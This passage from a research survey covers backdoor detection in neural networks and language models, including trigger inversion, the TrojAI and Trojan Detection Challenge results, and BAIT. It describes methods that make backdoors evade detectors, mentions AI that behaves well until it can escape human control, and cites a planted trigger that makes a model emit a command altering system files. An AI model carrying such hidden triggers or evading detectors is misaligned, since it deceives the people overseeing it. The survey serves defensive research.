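The reconstructed trigger may differ from the attacker's. For a white square of 16 pixels on road signs, the search found a mask of size 14.7 in the same place. But for a square of 3,481 pixels in another face-recognition network, it found a mask of size 311 in a different part of the picture, and this substitute activated the backdoor just as reliably. Wang and colleagues tried to repair this network by switching off the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the substitute. The substitute's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Briefly retraining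 the network to ignore the substitute was more effective and cut the original trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

### Deciding where to search

Searching every class for a trigger is slow. For a face recognition network with 1,283 classes, the search took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, or 14.6 seconds per class. Wang and colleagues report that more complicated networks can take up to 17 days. If a trigger might work on only one source class, such as stop signs, the defender has to search every pair of source and target. The face network has 1.6 million such pairs, which would take about nine months at the same speed.

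One shortcut is to stop every search after a few steps and continue only with the classes that have the smallest masks. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu et al., 2021) found that this can discard the true target class. In one TrojAI network, the target's mask was still larger than most others after ten steps.

Their alternative, K-Arm, treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each class or pair of classes is an arm, and playing it means searching a little longer for a smaller mask:

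1. Search briefly on every arm.
2. Score each arm. The score is higher if its mask has been shrinking quickly and if the mask is already small.
3. With probability 0.7, continue with the highest-scoring arm. Otherwise, pick an arm at random.
4. Update the scores and repeat until a mask is small enough or time runs out.

Masks for clean classes tend to stop shrinking early, so their scores fall. The random picks let K-Arm return to a target class whose mask was slow to shrink at first. K-Arm also saves time by dropping unlikely classes before the search begins. Poisoning tends to raise the network's score for the target class even on clean pictures, so K-Arm keeps only classes that often rank near the top. For networks with 1,000 classes, this left about 20.

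Shen and colleagues compared the methods on seven backdoored and seven clean networks of that size. Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours per network and classified 71% of them correctly. K-Arm took less than four minutes and classified all 14 correctly. K-Arm was less reliable on TrojAI's networks. In about 10% of the backdoored networks sampled there, the true target's mask never became the smallest.

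### Small triggers in clean networks

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that Neural Cleanse in effect searches for the smallest adversarial patch, a sticker that makes a network fail whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. The method relies on such patches being large in clean networks, but often they aren't. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse found near-perfect triggers for classes that nobody had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one of these triggers looked like an actual airplane and made the network output "airplane".

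Searching harder can make this worse, because it also finds smaller masks for clean classes. K-Arm therefore adds a symmetry test. If two classes resemble each other, similarly small changes turn either one into the other. A planted backdoor usually works in only one direction. In TrojAI's second to fourth rounds, testing both directions raised K-Arm's average accuracy from 78% to 89%. An attacker who knew about the test could presumably plant a second backdoor in the opposite direction.

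*Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) compares the internal features that a reconstructed trigger changes with those that already distinguish the two classes. If the two sets of features largely overlap, the trigger is probably natural. In the same three rounds, existing scanners could wrongly flag hundreds of clean networks. The comparison removed 78% to 100% of these false alarms but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%.

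Another way to exclude implausible triggers is to restrict their shape. Forty scattered pixels have the same mask size as one block of forty, but a real trigger such as a sticker would be a single block. Reese and colleagues describe SRI's TopoTrigger, which adds a penalty that steers the search towards masks with fewer separate pieces. The penalty is based on persistent homology, which tracks how many pieces a shape has as a threshold on its pixel values changes. A second penalty makes repeated searches return different shapes and colours, so that one of them is more likely to be the real trigger.

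SRI then passes the candidates to a classifier trained on labelled networks, so TopoTrigger needs a reference set. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for each tenfold increase in the number of labelled networks. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which tests a new attack against Neural Cleanse, uses a simpler shape penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

Restricting the trigger's shape also reduces computation. In object detection, each picture contains many candidate objects, and older scanners needed about 50 hours per network, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. A group at Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by limiting masks to polygons and focusing on objects whose classification was already moving towards the target.

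### Searching for words

Gradient descent works by changing an input slightly, which text does not allow. A language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. A defender can adjust the embedding directly, but the result may not correspond to any word. In one TrojAI network, the trigger was the word "immensity". The adjusted embedding activated the backdoor on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest word, "lankan", activated it on only a quarter of them.

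Searching over tokens doesn't solve the problem. The model splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity", but a token search returned "im", "van" and "duty". Those tokens worked 70% of the time, but they don't form a word.

Liu, Shen and colleagues, in *PICCOLO*, search over whole words instead. They represent the unknown trigger word as a list *x* of about 7,000 probabilities, one for each word in a dictionary. Two matrix multiplications turn this list into embeddings:

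*e* = *x* · *W* · *E*

The matrix *W* contains the tokens of each word, and *E* contains the embedding of each token. If *x* gives one word a probability of 1, *e* consists of that word's usual embeddings, and the model behaves normally. If *x* is 70% "immensity" and 30% "belief", *e* is a blend of the two words' embeddings, and gradient descent can change the proportions gradually. The three tokens of "immensity" always have the same weight because they share one probability.

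PICCOLO then tries the most likely words, alone and in pairs, and flags the model if any word or pair works on more than 90% of clean sentences. This test often misses long triggers. In one network with a seven-word trigger, no single word or pair from the trigger reliably activated the backdoor.

A second test therefore measures how much the model relies on a word's presence. Liu and colleagues train a linear classifier to detect the word in a sentence from the model's internal summary of that sentence. They then compare the features this classifier uses with those that most affect the model's answer. For "belief", one of the seven words, the overlap was 193, above the cut-off of 170. The maximum in a clean comparison network was 119. Without this test, PICCOLO's accuracy in one TrojAI round fell from 91% to 77%. But when the test flags a model, it doesn't supply a working trigger, so the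 buyer again has no demonstration of the backdoor.

PICCOLO is also limited by its dictionary. When Liu and colleagues chose trigger words from outside it, PICCOLO caught only 53% to 58% of the backdoored models. Dictionaries that included those words raised this to 83% to 87% but needed more memory. PICCOLO still tries every class in turn, which is impossible for a language model that writes free text.

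### Results in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues list trigger inversion results from three groups in 17 rounds. The table leaves out the one round on large language models. Each cell gives the AUROC, with the cross-entropy loss in brackets.

| Round | Purdue | Indiana University | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 (0.30) | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.71 (6.19) | 0.88 (0.47) |
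| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.65 (1.54) | 0.91 (0.37) |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.61 (1.35) | 0.93 (0.34) |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 0.94 (0.33) | 0.95 (0.31) | – |
| Sentiment of text, April 2021 | 0.94 (0.26) | 0.79 (0.79) | – |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 (0.30) | 0.83 (0.51) | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 (0.31) | 0.84 (0.60) | – |
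| Several text tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 (0.33) | 0.75 (0.59) | 0.85 (0.48) |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 (0.17) | – | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | – | 0.86 (0.48) |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 (0.28) | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | – | – | 1.00 (0.11) |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | – | – | 1.00 (0.06) |
| Android malware, November 2023 | – | – | 0.99 (0.29) |
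| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | – | 0.71 (0.65) |

The Purdue group, which developed K-Arm and PICCOLO, had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96 in all eleven of its rounds, and its loss was always below TrojAI's original target of 0.347. Weight analysis reached higher scores but was less consistent. In the object-detection round of February 2023, where architectures and training data varied, Purdue's search scored 0.93, ICSI's statistics 0.75 and the linear classifier 0.52. This fits how the methods work, since a search for a trigger depends much less on how closely the suspect network resembles earlier ones. In the image round of September 2022, however, the linear classifier scored 0.99 and trigger inversion 0.86.

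The other two groups' scores range from 0.61 to 1.00. Indiana's loss of 6.19 in August 2020 is about nine times that of constant guessing, so its detector must have been confidently wrong about some networks. SRI's perfect scores are not clear evidence for trigger inversion, because the only SRI method that Reese and colleagues describe for those two rounds does not reconstruct a trigger. It measures how strongly an agent's decisions respond to small changes in ordinary inputs, and a trained classifier uses those measurements to judge whether the agent has a backdoor. On network traffic, the only inversion result was SRI's 0.71, and ICSI's weight analysis did little better, at 0.72.

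The scores for March 2021 are also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues explain that many triggers in that round's training set reappeared in the test set, so a detector could succeed by learning those triggers. For that round, they added a trained classifier to their entry.

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion achieved an acceptable AUROC or loss in more than half of all TrojAI rounds. The table makes the method look more successful than that because it covers only rounds for which a group had a result to report. It omits the PDF malware round and a later question-answering round, although weight analysis did well in both. Either nobody reported trying inversion in those rounds, or the attempts failed.

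### When the assumptions fail

According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is consistent and that it is small in feature space, meaning that it changes little in the network's internal representation of an input. The outlier test also assumes that few classes are targets.

In the ten-class example, the target would have escaped detection if its mask had been 57 or larger, because its index would have been below 2. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect on 32-by-32-pixel images of road signs, where they could no longer detect a white square larger than 14 by 14 pixels. In the network with 1,283 faces, they could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the picture, because clean classes there need larger masks. People would notice a sticker of that size, but a faint pattern or a colour filter can cover a whole photograph without looking suspicious.

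The comparison becomes unreliable when the attacker targets several classes, even if every trigger is small. Suppose the attacker in the example also targets classes 0, 3 and 8, with masks of 14, 18 and 15. The median falls to 75 and the scaled deviation rises from 14.1 to 39.3, so the smallest mask has an index of 1.6 and all four targets go undetected. On handwritten digits, which also have ten classes, Wang and colleagues could detect at most three targets. With more, the search still reconstructed the triggers, but the comparison between classes failed. K-Arm avoids this by comparing the smallest mask with a fixed size, but someone has to choose a suitable size for each kind of network.

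*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a similar result for an attack with many triggers and targets. On CIFAR-10, the highest index was 1.65 in the backdoored network and 1.32 in a clean one. Several triggers for the same target are easier to deal with. When Wang and colleagues planted nine such triggers, one run found only one of them, but three rounds of searching and repairing reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

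Inconsistent triggers, such as a photo filter that changes each picture differently, are a more basic problem because one mask and one pattern cannot describe them. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues note that earlier methods fail on such triggers because they look for a fixed pattern in the input. Their method also looks for regularities in the network's internal features, and Reese and colleagues report that it reached 93% accuracy.

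A trigger that varies between inputs sometimes still leaves a pattern that a detector can find. PICCOLO classified at least 90% of models correctly when the trigger was a sentence structure, because the restructured sentences often contained phrases such as "when you". Shen and colleagues tested an attack that generates a different trigger for each picture. The mask reconstructed for the target class was not unusually small, but K-Arm's preliminary filter still identified all eight backdoored networks without a false alarm.

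A trigger can also consist of several parts that must appear together. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes such a backdoor in an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Neural Cleanse found large masks that worked for arbitrary classes, so the true target did not stand out. When the search allowed only small masks, the reconstructed triggers did not work. To save time, the test covered only 100 classes and always included the true target, which made the task easier than it would be for a buyer.

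A defender who guesses the form of such a trigger can detect the backdoor more accurately. SRI studied backdoors that need two triggers, one in a picture and one in the question a model is asked about it. Searching for both triggers at once raised the AUROC from 0.6 to 0.92.

### Why a signature defeats the search

Gradient descent can find a learned patch for two reasons. First, one mask and pattern can activate the backdoor on all the clean pictures. Second, the network tends to respond to an incomplete patch. If half of the yellow square already raises the score for "speed limit", the gradient points towards adding the rest.

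A group at Indiana University found that the output of a backdoored network often changes slowly around triggered inputs, which makes the trigger easier for gradient descent to find. Their attack, GRASP, makes the output change more sharply there and defeats gradient-based inversion, although the trigger is still an ordinary learned one.

The signature check of Goldwasser and colleagues removes both advantages. A valid signature depends on the rest of the input, so a signature copied from one loan application fails on the next. A single pattern could work on every application only if it replaced the entire application with a correctly signed one. That mask would be as large as the input, so it would not stand out as unusually small, and the defender would have to forge a signature to find it.

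The search also cannot approach a valid signature gradually, because a signature with one wrong digit is as invalid as a random one. Until the search happens to hit a valid signature, the loss it minimises is the same as for the clean classifier, so the gradient of that loss contains no information about the backdoor.

The weights contain only the verification key, so no efficient search can produce a new working trigger, even if the defender changes the search, for instance by allowing a different pattern for each input or using signals from inside the signature check. A learned patch has no such protection, and whether a search finds it depends on the computing time available and how well the defender has guessed the trigger's form.

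## Backdoors trained to evade detectors: the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

Most of the detection scores so far come from backdoors that nobody had designed to escape a detector. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge, which ran from July to November 2022, asked on its website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), "How hard is it to detect hidden functionality that is trying to stay hidden?" Early studies had suggested that standard backdoors are easy to find, while Goldwasser and colleagues had just proved that some are practically impossible to find. The organisers also had in mind future AI systems that might behave well until they can escape human control, and they called backdoors the closest existing analogue. Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 submitted entries.

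### The networks and the tasks

The networks classified small pictures from four standard datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and German road signs (GTSRB). Mazeika and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks on the digits, larger convolutional networks called Wide ResNets on the objects, and vision transformers on the road signs. Each backdoor made the network assign a single target label to every picture with the trigger. In the detection track, half of the triggers were small patches of random black and white pixels, and the other half were random patterns blended into the whole picture.

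To make the backdoors harder to find, the organisers started from clean networks and trained the backdoored copies to stay similar to clean ones and to ignore any pattern except the right trigger. Several of the organisers describe this method in a companion paper, *How Hard Is Trojan Detection in DNNs?* (2023). Mazeika and colleagues report that, on the digit networks, the best of three detectors had an AUROC of 0.941 on standard backdoors but only 0.739 on backdoors made this way.

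The competition had four tracks, followed by a final round for the detection teams. The last two columns compare the best entry with the organisers' best baseline.

| Track | Networks | Task | Measure | Baseline | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3,000, half backdoored | Decide which have a backdoor | AUROC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Target label | 2,000, all backdoored | Name the target output | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
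| Trigger location | 2,000, all backdoored | Outline the patch | Overlap with the true patch | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Evasion | 200 from each entrant | Build backdoors that escape three detectors | Highest AUROC of the three (lower is better) | 0.739 | 0.493 |
| Final round | 1,000, half backdoored | Detect one entrant's evasive backdoors | AUROC | 0.603 | 1.0000 |

The test set in the detection track had 500 backdoored and 500 clean networks, which makes 250,000 pairs of one backdoored and one clean network. The winner's AUROC of 0.9998 means it ranked only about 50 of these pairs in the wrong order. The next two teams scored 0.9996 and 0.995.

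The baselines were three published detectors. Neural Cleanse searches for small triggers, and ABS looks for individual neurons that can force a particular label. MNTD uses labelled networks to tune a set of inputs and a small classifier, then runs the inputs through the suspect network and passes the outputs to the classifier.

Part of the gap between baselines and entrants may come from how the organisers set up the comparison. They had rewritten Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to the contest's networks. In the forum post *Primary Round Concluded*, Mantas Mazeika (mmazeika, 2022) said the organisers had not yet asked the original authors to check these versions. Neither method learns from labelled networks, whereas the entrants had 1,000 of them.

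The entrants did much worse at locating the trigger. The organisers scored each guess by the area the guessed and true patches share, divided by the total area the two cover. The best entry scored 28.4%, even though the entrants had 500 solved examples to learn from and knew that every network had a backdoor. A guess of the right size and shape would score about the same, 28.6%, if it were shifted by a third of its width sideways and a third of its height downwards.

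A low overlap can be misleading when a search finds a substitute trigger that also works. Mazeika and colleagues think this mattered little here, because they had trained the networks to ignore wrong triggers. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark for language models that includes an attack designed to evade detection, shows a similar gap between detecting backdoors and recovering them. Some techniques flag poisoned models, but none reliably recovers the backdoor.

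### Winning with summaries of the weights

Three employees of the trading company Exness won the detection track. They computed a few simple statistics of the weights in each layer of a network, joined them into one list, and trained simple regression models on these lists. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025), which reused the method, gives the statistics as the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation. If each layer of a digit network counts once, the list has only 25 numbers. The training set had 250 labelled networks for each dataset, which is plenty for a model with 25 inputs.

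The Exness team used trigger inversion as well as these statistics to reach 0.9998. Mazeika and colleagues report that the statistics worked well on the digits and both CIFAR datasets, but don't say the same of the road-sign transformers. Most winning teams chose different methods for different datasets. In Exness' *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), team member Pavel Pleskov recalls that the team developed three solutions over four months, finding a new approach when rivals caught up on the leaderboard. Their score shows how well a team can do with months to fit its methods to four known kinds of network.

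The linear classifier in a later paper, *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, also performed well on the contest's networks, which confirms that their weights contain a lot of information about the backdoors. Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that such simple methods worked on such large networks, and suggest that it may be difficult to insert a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights.

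Part of this success may have come from how the networks were trained. The organisers made each backdoored network by training a clean one further, and they mention no matching extra training for the clean networks in the test. If the clean networks had none, a weight classifier could have detected the extra training rather than the backdoor.

The organisers knew that such side effects could spoil the contest. Soon after it began, an entrant found a loophole in the validation networks. In *Addition to the competition rules* (2022), mmazeika announced a ban on features that were "clearly loopholes", such as a counter, stored in some networks, of how many batches of data they had trained on. But the rule allowed any feature derived from the trained weights, which extra training also changes.

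### The evasion track and its flawed score

Entrants in the evasion track received 200 clean digit networks and 200 specifications, each naming a trigger and a target label. They had to submit one backdoored network for each specification. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, the server rejected submissions with an average ASR below 97%. It tested the rest with three detectors:

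- MNTD, which the server trained afresh on each entrant's own submissions and on clean networks;
- a detector based on the network's accuracy;
- a detector that put random patterns on pictures and checked whether the network's answers piled up on one label, as they do when a backdoor responds to many patterns besides its trigger.

An entry's score was the highest AUROC that any of the three detectors achieved against it. The best three entries scored 0.493, 0.526 and 0.542, all close to chance.

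This score was flawed because entrants could improve it by pushing a detector's AUROC well below 0.5 if the detector followed fixed rules. Two of the three did, while MNTD learned from the submitted networks. An AUROC of 0.2 means that the detector ranks the clean network above the backdoored one in 80% of pairs, so reversing its ranking gives an AUROC of 0.8. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could have detected the submitted networks better than chance in this way, but add that the winning entries still beat the organisers' own evasive backdoors after allowing for it.

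The result for MNTD doesn't have this problem. In each test, MNTD trained on 160 of the entrant's 200 networks and classified the other 40. Even with labelled examples of the same attack, it did no better than guessing on the winning entries. The organisers believed that no earlier attack had completely evaded MNTD under these conditions.

All three detectors, however, use only a network's outputs, so entrants seeking a good score had no reason to hide traces in the weights, where the Exness team looked for them.

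### Perfect scores in the final round

For the final round, the organisers built 1,000 digit networks, half of them backdoored, using the method of NJUST, the team that had come second in evasion with a score of 0.526. They had planned to use the winner's method. Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS scored between 0.490 and 0.603 on these networks. Two entrants, Di Tang and the team IUB, reached 1.00, and Exness scored 0.997. Mazeika and colleagues report that IUB ran a deep classifier designed for time series directly on the weights.

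The contest gave entrants no labelled examples of NJUST's attack to train their detectors on, which makes a perfect score more meaningful. In *Final Round Dataset* (2022), mmazeika wrote that there was no training set because the organisers wanted to see how well existing detectors coped with a new attack. The rules required entrants to use their earlier detectors without modification.

The entrants still knew a lot about what they would face:

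- The triggers followed the same pattern as in the detection track, where entrants had received 125 clean and 125 backdoored digit networks.
- Entrants could pool the data from all tracks, according to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ*, which gave them another 200 clean digit networks. A detector that knows precisely what clean networks look like can flag anything else, including an attack it has never seen.
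- The contest's general rules let teams use statistics of the unlabelled test networks, for instance by sorting them into clusters. If 1,000 networks fall into two clear groups of 500, a detector needs very little further information to tell which group has the backdoors. The organisers don't say whether the winners did this, but a buyer with a single downloaded model could not.

Di Tang had also won the evasion track, and so had recent experience of building networks of this kind.

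NJUST's backdoors evaded detectors trained specifically to find them, but other detectors separated the backdoored networks perfectly from clean ones. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading existing detectors is weak evidence that a backdoor is undetectable. The result covers only one attack, on small networks that classify handwritten digits. The organisers limited the evasion track to such networks so that nobody would create harmful backdoors in advanced models.

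NJUST also had no chance to respond to IUB's weight classifier. In the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Evasive Trojans Track* (2022), attackers could submit up to five times a day for about three months and see how the three known detectors scored their networks. That track closed on 24 October. The final round opened on 2 November and lasted a few days, according to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Detection Track* (2022). With the same daily feedback from IUB's classifier, an attacker might have learned to evade it too, but the contest did not test this.

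### Different training settings, same backdoor

Yan and colleagues tested the winning detector against an attack devised after it, but on language models that classify text. Their attacker does not train against any detector and only changes how intensely the model learns from the poisoned data. People who build benchmarks usually install backdoors with typical training settings because these are efficient and make the backdoor work well. A real attacker trains a model once and might accept slower training, or a slightly less reliable backdoor, if the backdoor is harder to find.

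The researchers compared typical training with a gentler version, which stops as soon as the backdoor works well enough, and a more intense one, which continues long after that point. They tested three detectors. One was Exness's method, rebuilt with 100 labelled models that used typical settings. The others were PICCOLO and DBS, a similar method that searches for trigger text. On sentiment models from TrojAI's January 2022 round, all three worked reasonably well:

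| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 69% | 0% |
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% |

In the main experiment, Yan and colleagues made 18 comparisons, one for each combination of two datasets, three kinds of trigger and the three detectors. Gentler and more intense training both made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of them. In the worst case, the share of backdoored models that the weight statistics flagged fell from 100% to 0%. The next table shows the share that each detector flagged in further tests with other models.

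| Model and task | Detector | Typical training | Gentler | More intense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-Base, hate speech | Weight statistics | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| | PICCOLO | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| | DBS | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| RoBERTa-Large, hate speech | Weight statistics | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| | PICCOLO | 62% | 37% | 57% |
| | DBS | 44% | 21% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, film reviews | Weight statistics | 77% | 17% | 7% |

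The backdoors in this table all had an ASR above 90%, and ordinary accuracy barely changed. In the main experiment, gentler training made the backdoors less effective. Their average ASR ranged from 74% to 91%, so none of those groups would have met the 2022 contest's minimum of 97%. With more intense training, the ASR was 100% in five of six cases.

The two changes defeat trigger searches for different reasons. After gentler training, the search still has a gradient to follow, but the true trigger has a weaker effect. In one example, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after typical training, so a search might reach it without identifying it as a trigger. After more intense training, the model responds only to the exact trigger, and the gradient around it contains almost no information. On the hate-speech data, DBS still easily found a trigger made of one rare word,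 however the model was trained.

The weight statistics failed for a reason that is easier to fix. More intense training moves the weights much further from those of a clean model, to values absent from the classifier's labelled examples. The classifier was trained to detect a different change in the weights, so it missed these backdoors even though they changed the weights more than usual. Yan and colleagues suggest adding intensely trained models to the labelled set, but do not test this. The defender would also need clean models trained equally intensely, or the classifier might learn to flag unusual training settings instead of backdoors.

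These results don't show how Exness's detector would have done against the same changes in the contest. Yan and colleagues used fewer labelled models and a different type of network, and their percentages depend on the detector's threshold, while the contest's AUROC does not. But their attacker used no special technique and still defeated detectors that had done well on a standard benchmark. A high score on backdoors with typical settings is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch backdoors with other settings.

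### Who moves last

In each of these exchanges, the side that acted last did better. The organisers' evasive training weakened the existing detectors, but entrants with labelled examples of the resulting networks then built nearly perfect detectors. Attackers who could practise against three known detectors reduced their performance to chance, but weight classifiers then identified NJUST's networks perfectly. When Yan and colleagues changed the training settings, a detector based on the contest's winning method missed most or all of the backdoors in several tests.

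*Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, 2024) studies what happens if the exchange continues. The attacker, who knows the detector, retrains the backdoored network to evade it, the detector recalibrates on the new network, and the two steps repeat. Sahabandu proves that the attacker wins. The proof applies to detectors that judge a network by its outputs, so it is consistent with MNTD's performance falling to chance in the evasion track. It does not cover detectors that read the weights, like the one IUB used in the final round.

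The order of moves also determines how each result relates to the theorems. In the final round, the attacker committed first, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs, but NJUST's backdoors failed against detectors that already existed. Yan and colleagues fixed the detectors first, as in Pichler and colleagues' theorem. Neither experiment tested whether an attacker using ordinary training could produce a backdoor that survives every later weight classifier.

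In practice, whether the attacker or the defender moves last depends on how people use the detector. If a model repository publishes its scanner, attackers move last, because they can test a backdoored model privately and upload it only once it passes. The repository can move last instead by keeping every upload and rescanning it whenever a better detector appears, but some users may already have installed the model by then.

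## Searching language models for triggers and target outputs

Neural Cleanse works on image classifiers because pixel values can change gradually and the network has a short list of possible outputs. A chatbot takes discrete words as input and has no short list of possible outputs. PICCOLO blends words so that the input can change gradually, but this does not narrow down the possible outputs.

A defender who knows neither the trigger nor the target output has too many candidates to try them all. Llama-2, a widely used open model, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which allows roughly 3 × 10²² triggers of five tokens and about 10⁴⁵ target outputs of ten tokens. Gradients don't guide the search well either. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the loss oscillates so severely during trigger inversion on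 language models that the search does not settle on a trigger or a target.

A search for triggers can also find ordinary words that legitimately produce the target output. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which correctly pushes a model towards calling a review positive. A search for words that produce the answer "positive" will find it, so the defender has to exclude such words beforehand. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, add a verification stage that they call critical. After the search, this stage uses rewordings that keep a prompt's meaning, along with special perturbations, to separate planted triggers from other strings that happen to have the same effect.

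### Searching for the target instead

BAIT, a scanner published in 2025 by the Purdue group behind K-Arm and PICCOLO, searches for the target output instead of the trigger. This works because a language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it. Suppose an attacker trains a model to write "Purple lanterns never pay rent" whenever the trigger appears. The model also learns that "never" follows "Purple lanterns", so given the first word, it tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

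BAIT uses this as follows:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary and place it at the start of the model's reply to each of several ordinary prompts.
2. Average the probability of every possible next token over the prompts, and choose the token with the highest average.
3. Add that token to the reply and repeat, so that a sequence builds up.
4. Do this for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if one of the sequences is abnormally certain whatever the prompt.

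If *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ are the prompts and *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ the tokens chosen so far, the next token is

*y*ₜ₊₁ = the *v* that maximises (1/*n*) Σᵢ P(*v* | *x*ᵢ, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ).

In an invented example with three prompts, a backdoored model might give "never" a probability of 0.96, 0.91 and 0.95 after "Purple lanterns", for an average of 0.94. A clean model's most likely next word on average might be "hung", with probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10 and an average of 0.15, because its continuation depends on the prompt's topic.

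With 20 prompts, sequences of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, BAIT requires about 13 million next-token predictions, while there are about 10⁹⁰ possible targets of that length. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so it works with black-box access. It also doesn't need a reference set.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) summarises the published results for BAIT. On 153 language models with eight designs and six types of attack, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for the existing methods tested alongside it. In TrojAI's language-model round, BAIT's AUROC was 1.00.

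All of this assumes that the target is a fixed text. If a backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, the reply depends on the request, so there is no single sentence to complete. *bi-GRPO* (2025) tested BAIT on one model with a backdoor of this kind, and BAIT missed it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT also missed backdoors triggered by the length of the input. The TrojAI models that drifted into advertisements pose the same problem because they tailored each advertisement to the user's question.

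The target must also affect the model's predictions on ordinary inputs. Fine-tuning on a fixed sentence has this effect, but the signature check of Goldwasser and colleagues does not, so BAIT would not detect it.

### Forcing an output without finding its trigger

The second Trojan Detection Challenge, at NeurIPS in 2023, reversed BAIT's problem by giving entrants the target outputs and asking for the triggers. The stated aim, in NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), was to advance methods for detecting hidden functionality, but entrants didn't have to decide whether a model had a backdoor because they already knew that it did. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 188 participants for the smaller of the two models and 121 for the larger.

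*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition's design. The organisers planted 1,000 backdoors in each of two versions of Pythia, an open language model, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each set had 100 target texts with ten triggers apiece. Entrants received all the targets but the triggers for only 20 of them, which left 800 triggers to find. In one example, a sentence about investing part of one's income in "magic leap" made the model write a command that alters system files.

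The organisers scored two things. Recall measures how closely the submitted strings match the planted triggers. For target *i*, with planted triggers *Y*ᵢ and submitted strings *X*ᵢ, it is

recallᵢ = (1/|*Y*ᵢ|) Σ_{*y* ∈ *Y*ᵢ} max_{*x* ∈ *X*ᵢ} BLEU(*x*, *y*).

BLEU is a standard measure of the overlap between two texts, which counts the words and runs of words they share and ranges from 0 to 1. Each planted trigger gets the BLEU score of the submitted string that most resembles it. The other measure, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), does not use the planted triggers. It runs the model on each submitted string and uses BLEU to compare the output with the target text. An entry's final score was the average of the two measures.

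| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ (organisers' baseline) | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA (organisers' baseline) | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT (organisers' baseline) | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA, published code | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences in the style of the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | – |

The winners could make the model produce almost any target text, but the strings they used were no closer to the planted triggers than random sentences. Random sentences have nonzero recall because they share a few words with the planted triggers by chance.

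The winning method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), handles discrete tokens by using the gradient only to pick candidate replacements. At each position in a string, the gradient gives a rough estimate of which replacement tokens would make the target more likely. GCG measures how a random sample of these replacements actually changes the target's likelihood, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

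The team that won on the smaller model explains its changes in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024). The usual objective weights every token of the target equally, but one improbable token is enough to make the output diverge from the target, so the team concentrated on the least likely token. It also tuned the settings, which cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17. The team submitted 20 strings for each of 80 targets, which would have taken about 53 hours on one graphics card at the original speed, over the contest's limit of 48, but takes less than eight at the new speed.

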